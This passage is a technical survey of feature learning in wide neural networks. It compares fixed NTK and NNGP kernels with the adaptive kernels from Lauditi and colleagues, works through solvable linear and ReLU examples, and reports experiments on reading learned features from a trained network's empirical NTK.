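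Gradient descent in the rich regime does something similar. At the start of training, the gradient for hidden neuron j is proportional to aⱼ times the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the examples that activate it. A large step along this gradient turns the neurons towards w* or away from it, depending on the sign of aⱼ. The network can then build the cubic part from neurons that respond to z, provided it has biases. In the lazy regime the gradient is the same, but the neurons turn by a negligible angle.

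The linear part makes this target easy to learn because it makes the average of yᵢxᵢ point along w*. With the cubic part alone, that average is zero apart from noise, and the pull on a neuron towards w* is proportional to the square of its initial overlap with w*, which is typically about 1/100. Finding the direction therefore takes many more examples.

Quadratic networks show more clearly what a fixed kernel lacks. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose activation squares its input, trained on a quadratic target. Such a network computes Σⱼ (wⱼ·x)² = xᵀSx, where S = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is the trace of S, or the sum of its eigenvalues. For the corresponding kernel, the squared norm of the same function is the sum of the *squared* eigenvalues. A matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue of 1 and a matrix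 with a hundred eigenvalues of 0.1 both have a squared norm of 1, but their traces are 1 and 10. Weight decay therefore favours functions that depend on few directions, and the kernel norm does not. Erba and colleagues show that the network outperforms linear and kernel methods on this task.

Moving the hidden weights can also hurt generalisation. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Dogan, 2026) splits the first layer's weights into a part along the few directions the target depends on and a part perpendicular to them. SGD changes the perpendicular part too. Those changes start out spread evenly over all directions but develop a few dominant ones, which makes the learned representation noisier and raises the test error. In simulations with ReLU networks, freezing the perpendicular part gave better generalisation than training it.

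### Fixed kernels fall behind as data grow

The CIFAR-10 comparisons between kernels and finite networks used one training set size, so they do not show whether the gap is constant or grows with the data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran measured in 2022 how quickly the test error falls as the training set grows. In several realistic settings, the error of finite networks fell with a better exponent than that of regression with the NTK at initialisation, whether infinite-width or empirical. A difference in exponents matters more than a few points of accuracy because the ratio between the errors keeps growing with the data. If one error fell like m^(−0.2) and the other like m^(−0.3), where m is the training set size, their ratio would double with every thousandfold increase in data.

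In 2020, Fort and others computed the empirical NTK at many points during standard training. The kernel changed rapidly at first, and after three or four passes through the data, regression with the current kernel outperformed regression with the initial one by a factor of three. The kernel then changed more slowly, and regression with it matched the accuracy of the fully trained network after 15% to 45% of the training time. This suggested that a short period of feature learning followed by kernel regression might describe all of training.

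Vyas and coauthors disagreed with part of this account. They let the kernel adapt to a fixed number of examples, then used it for regression on increasingly large training sets, where it did not match the network's exponent. They also found that the kernel kept changing through most of training. The two results are compatible, since a kernel can become good early and still improve with more data, but they rule out any theory in which the features stop changing after a fixed amount of data.

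These experiments don't show whether the trained network performs kernel regression with the final kernel or computes something that no single kernel describes.

### Two adaptive kernels

In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) answer this question for infinitely wide networks in μP. They find two adaptive kernels that mirror K and Θ. One comes from noisy training that runs until it samples from a Bayesian posterior, and the other from noise-free gradient flow with weight decay. The table lists the limits in the order they are taken, with the training set fixed throughout.

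| Kernel | Noise in training | Order of limits | Strength γ₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNGP kernel | fixed temperature T | infinite time, then infinite width | goes to zero last |
| Adaptive Bayesian kernel | fixed temperature T | infinite time, then infinite width | fixed |
| NTK | none | infinite width at a finite time | goes to zero last |
| Adaptive NTK | none, with weight decay | infinite width, then infinite time | fixed |

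In both rows with a fixed γ₀, the infinitely wide network makes a single deterministic prediction. Lauditi and colleagues therefore compare their kernels with the NNGP posterior mean, without its variance, and with the NTK prediction without the random initial function.

### The Bayesian kernel

The adaptive Bayesian kernel follows from the posterior over the matrix Ĉ, the average product of the hidden activations on the training inputs. In the lazy regime the prior's penalty for moving Ĉ, which is proportional to n, outweighs the evidence from the labels. In the rich regime the network's output has a prior variance of order 1/n, and multiplying the loss by γ₀²n reduces the assumed label noise to T/(γ₀²n). The labels are then very surprising under the prior, and the evidence also grows in proportion to n. The log posterior of a kernel Φ becomes, up to terms that do not grow with n,

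−n [ ½γ₀² yᵀ(Φ + T I)⁻¹y + R(Φ) ],

where R(Φ) is the prior's penalty per neuron. As n grows the posterior concentrates on the Φ that minimises the bracket. The first term makes Φ larger in the direction of the labels, and R pulls it back to K. When γ₀ goes to zero, only R remains and Φ = K.

The mean prediction has the familiar form,

f(x) = Φ(x)ᵀ(Φ + T I)⁻¹y,

with the learned kernel in place of the fixed one. (Lauditi and colleagues also allow a different weight decay in each layer, which here is set to 1 throughout.)

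The individual neurons show how the kernel changes. Let h be the vector of a hidden neuron's inputs on the training set, which is Gaussian under the prior, and let α = (Φ + T I)⁻¹y be the regression coefficients. In the posterior, the density of h is the Gaussian density multiplied by

exp(½γ₀² (Σᵢ αᵢφ(hᵢ))²).

Neurons whose activations line up with the coefficients, in either sign, become more common, and the others rarer. The distribution is no longer Gaussian. Since α depends on Φ, and Φ is the average of φ(h)φ(h)ᵀ over this distribution, α and Φ have to be solved for together. With nonlinear activations there is no closed form, so Lauditi and colleagues estimate the averages from random Gaussian samples and solve a nested optimisation problem that minimises over the kernels and maximises over auxiliary matrices that enforce the kernels' definitions.

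### A case that can be solved by hand

The calculation is short for a network with one hidden layer and linear activations. The data are whitened, which here means that the training inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the initial kernel on the training set is the identity matrix. The label vector y has length 1 and there is no noise.

Only the direction of y changes. Call the kernel's overlap with it c = yᵀΦy, so that α = y/c. A neuron's component along the labels, h·y, has variance 1 under the prior. The extra factor exp(½γ₀²(h·y)²/c²) makes it a Gaussian with variance 1/(1 − γ₀²/c²). This variance has to equal c, since c is the average of (h·y)² over the neurons. Therefore

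c² − c − γ₀² = 0,  or  c = ½(1 + √(1 + 4γ₀²)).

The overlap is 1 before training. After training it is 1.08 at γ₀ = 0.3, 1.62 at γ₀ = 1 and 3.54 at γ₀ = 3. The kernel becomes I + (c − 1)yyᵀ, which is the old kernel plus a rank-one term in the direction of the labels.

In a deeper linear network, the overlap grows geometrically from layer to layer, so the last layer aligns most strongly with the labels. Layer l has overlap (1 + γ₀²/c_L)ˡ, where c_L is the overlap in the last of the L hidden layers. With two hidden layers and γ₀ = 1, the overlaps are 1.47 and 2.15. Lauditi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of noisy training at a width of 1,024.

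The spike has no effect on the predictions when the labels are noise-free. A new input that is a combination Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ of the training inputs has the kernel vector Φg, so its prediction is gᵀΦΦ⁻¹y = gᵀy, whatever Φ is. If the labels are noisy, the spike reduces how much the regularisation shrinks the fit along the label direction. With T = 0.5, the lazy network predicts 0.67gᵀy and the network with γ₀ = 1 predicts 0.74gᵀy. Learning the kernel can only rescale the linear fit in a linear network, but in a nonlinear network it also changes the shape of the prediction, because the neurons favoured by the labels compute different functions of the input.

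### The tangent kernel and weight decay

Without noise, the argument is about forces instead of probabilities. Weight decay of strength λ adds −λθ to the gradient flow. For a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by s multiplies the output by s^κ, where κ is the number of layers of weights, and it follows that ∇f·θ = κf. The output on the training set therefore obeys

df/dt = Θ_t(y − f) − λκf,

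where Θ_t is the NTK at time t. Once training has settled, the two terms balance and the prediction at any input is

f(x) = Θ_∞(x)ᵀ(Θ_∞ + λκI)⁻¹y.

This is kernel regression with the final, adaptive NTK and a regularisation constant of λκ. In the NTK parametrisation the same argument fails at infinite width, because weight decay drives the output to zero. In μP the learning updates and the decay are of the same order, so they can balance.

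Lauditi and colleagues analyze a ReLU network, φ(u) = max(0, u), with one hidden layer and a single training input x₁ of length 1 with label 1. If the feature-learning strength γ₀ is larger than the weight decay λ, training ends with an output of 1 − λ/γ₀ at x₁. If γ₀ is smaller than λ, weight decay drives the output to zero, even in μP.

Their solution also determines the prediction at other inputs. Components of the hidden weight vectors perpendicular to x₁ receive no gradient and decay away, as do neurons that x₁ does not activate. The surviving neurons point along x₁, and the network computes (1 − λ/γ₀)ReLU(ρ), where ρ is the cosine between x and x₁. With γ₀ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the final NTK is 1.8 at x₁ and 0.9 at 60 degrees from it, so kernel ridge regression with constant 0.2 gives 0.9/2.0 = 0.45 at 60 degrees. This is close to the 0.47 that Θ gives without decay. The predictions differ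 more at inputs perpendicular to x₁, where the rich network outputs 0, Θ gives 0.16 and K gives 0.32.

Without weight decay, the final network is generally not a kernel predictor. Suppose again that there is one training input x₁. At each moment the output at x changes by the ratio Θ_t(x, x₁)/Θ_t(x₁, x₁) times the change at x₁. The final prediction is an average of these ratios, weighted by how much of the label the network fitted at each stage of training. In the ReLU example at 60 degrees, the ratio is 0.471 at the start and approaches 0.5 as the neurons line up with x₁, so a network that fits part of the label early and part late ends with a prediction ratio between the two. Weight decay removes this dependence on earlier kernels, because old contributions fade like e^(−λt) while training on the remaining error keeps rebuilding the function with the current kernel.

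One can always write the trained function as a sum over the training examples by using a path kernel, which averages Θ_t over training. Domingos proposed this in 2020. Lauditi and colleagues object that the coefficients in this sum depend on the history of training, whereas those in kernel regression depend only on the final kernel and the labels.

The adaptive NTK depends on the network's training history. The balance equations fix the variance of the neurons' inputs but not their whole distribution. In one simulation, a linear network initialized with heavy-tailed Laplace weights satisfied the equations but did not end with Gaussian neurons. Finding the final kernel of a nonlinear network generally requires simulating its training at infinite width, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of examples times the number of time steps. Lazy kernels need no such simulation. The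 formula for the adaptive NTK therefore describes what kind of predictor a trained network is, but it does not reduce the computation needed to make a prediction.

### Tests on photographs

Lauditi and colleagues compared the formulas with networks of 5,000 hidden neurons trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, with the classes coded as numbers. With 300 training images, regression with the adaptive NTK closely reproduced the network's outputs on test images when training used weight decay, but not when it didn't. For networks trained with noise, the adaptive Bayesian kernel gave a close match.

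They then measured the test loss on airplanes and cars for different numbers of training images, with γ₀ = 0.3. Both adaptive kernels had a lower loss than the lazy ones, except in a narrow range of small training sets, where the rich networks overfitted and the fixed kernel did better. The lazy curves are for the NNGP kernel, with and without its posterior variance. Lauditi and colleagues state that the adaptive kernels also beat the NTK on large samples.

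The exception fits with their other results. For networks with one hidden layer and 200 examples, an intermediate γ₀ gave the lowest test loss. Stronger feature learning made convolutional networks overfit faster with 100 training images, but this effect was much weaker with 1,000. Adapting the kernel to the labels is risky when there are few labels, because random patterns in them can then shape the kernel too.

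A harder test used Bayesian ReLU networks with five hidden layers and 1,000 images. As γ₀ grew, the kernels of all the layers became more similar to the matrix of label products yyᵀ, starting with the last layer. The predicted kernels matched those of the trained networks, but the solver started from the trained networks' kernels with noise added. This shows that the networks' kernels are a stable solution of the equations, but not that someone could have found that solution without training a network.

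The experiments are smaller than the earlier CIFAR-10 comparisons. They are good evidence that the two formulas are correct, but only weak evidence about how much feature learning helps in practice.

### When the width grows with the data

Another group of theories seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In 2021, Li and Sompolinsky studied Bayesian linear networks with the NTK parametrisation in the proportional limit, where the width n and the number of examples m go to infinity at a fixed ratio. The labels affect the hidden layers in this limit, but the mean prediction is the same as in the lazy limit and only the variance changes. Pacelli and others later extended the approach to nonlinear networks.

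In a linear network with one hidden layer, if the output weights a are fixed and the hidden weights are Gaussian, the output is exactly a Gaussian process with covariance uK, where K(x, x′) = x·x′ and u = ‖a‖²/n. The labels can change this covariance only through the number u. With no label noise, u cancels out of the posterior mean uK(x)ᵀ(uK)⁻¹y and only scales the posterior variance.

The labels determine u through the competition between its prior and the evidence. The log posterior of u is, for large n and m,

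−½[ n(u − ln u) + m ln u + m r/u ],  with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/m.

The number r is the size of the labels relative to their expected size under the prior, so r = 1 for typical labels. If m = n, the maximum is at u = √r, so the posterior variance doubles when r = 4 and is unchanged when r = 1.

The same formula covers the rich regime. Fitting fixed labels in μP is equivalent to fitting labels that grow like √n in the NTK parametrisation, so r grows in proportion to n while m stays fixed. Setting m r = γ₀²n and ignoring m ln u gives u² − u − γ₀² = 0, the equation for c above. In linear networks, the limit where the number of examples grows with the width therefore describes the same effect as the limit where the size of the labels does.

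The disagreement is about nonlinear networks. If the labels only rescaled K, the kernel still would not favour one direction of the input, and a wide Bayesian network would need as many examples as regression with K to learn the cubic target above. Helias and colleagues describe rescaling and flexible adaptation as the two favoured views of feature learning in Bayesian networks, and they derive both from the same starting point. Lauditi and colleagues take the width to infinity first and find that lazy formulas describe rich networks badly, both in theory and in experiments. This does not refute the proportional theories in their own setting, because the output scale is different. However, Lauditi and colleagues warn that in that setting, where n is comparable to m, the hidden kernel is a random matrix whose eigenvalues differ considerably from those at infinite width, in either parametrisation.

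A solvable model by Rubin and others shows adaptation that no rescaling can reproduce. Mainali (2026) explains it step by step in *A solvable model of feature learning in a nonlinear network*. The network has two trainable layers and learns a target that depends on one input direction, with an easy linear part and a harder cubic part. The calculation isolates one neuron and measures how well it matches the part of the target that the other neurons leave unexplained. The posterior over that neuron's d weights then depends only on their overlap with the target's direction. The unexplained part depends on what the neurons have learned, so a self-consistency condition, like the one for c in the linear case, completes the calculation.

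Before the transition, the most probable overlap is zero and the hidden weights are equally likely to point in any direction. At the transition, the distribution of overlaps gains new peaks well away from zero, and the covariance of the hidden weights gains a term along the target's direction. Rubin and others connect this sudden change to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The network can also use what it learned from the linear part to learn the cubic part.

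In the linear example above, by contrast, the kernel changes smoothly as γ₀ increases. Huang and Deng therefore describe the shift from the lazy to the rich regime as a crossover that may or may not be sharp, depending on the model.

### Reading features from a trained network's kernel

A practical counterpart to the adaptive NTK is to train an ordinary finite network, compute its NTK at the end, and use that kernel for regression. *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* uses the name "empirical NTK hypothesis" for the claim that this regression approximates the trained network, and notes that nobody knows in general when it holds. Weight decay makes it hold at infinite width. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan described another condition in 2021, which is to start training from very small weights. The kernel can then take its final shape while the output is still close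 to zero, and afterwards it only grows in size, so nearly all of the fitting happens with a kernel of constant shape. The hypothesis worked well in the study of superconducting materials described earlier, where the trained kernel's errors were only slightly larger than the network's.

If the hypothesis holds, the eigenvectors of the final kernel might show what the network has learned. In the linear example, the spike along y is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, look for this kind of structure. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the idea on two small models in which the right answer is known.

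The first is a toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The second is a network with one hidden layer that learns modular addition, like adding hours on a clock. Such networks are known to represent each number by sines and cosines of a few frequencies. In both models the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the first few, and the eigenvectors before the drop matched the known features. Computing the kernel separately for each layer's weights also gave evidence of which layer held which features.

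By November 2026, Lin's group had given this line of work a lower priority. Lin (2026) explains in *Progress Report* that the group had conjectured the method might find features in general, because the eigenvectors aligned strikingly with sines and cosines in modular addition and some also appeared interpretable in a language model with 270 million parameters. The group then tried to explain the modular addition result with mean-field theory, which treats each neuron as a random draw from a shared distribution. It wanted to explain why a gap opened in the eigenvalues after the network had learned its features, and why the eigenvectors rotated towards those features during training. It worked through an existing analysis of networks trained to equilibrium with noise, and carried out a new analysis of the training dynamics. Lauditi and colleagues obtain their adaptive kernels by the same two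 routes.

The initial evidence for the conjecture was stronger in the toy models than in the language model. The toy models' features were known in advance, so researchers could check whether the eigenvectors matched them. The language model's features were not known, and an eigenvector that looks interpretable to a researcher is much weaker evidence that the network uses it.
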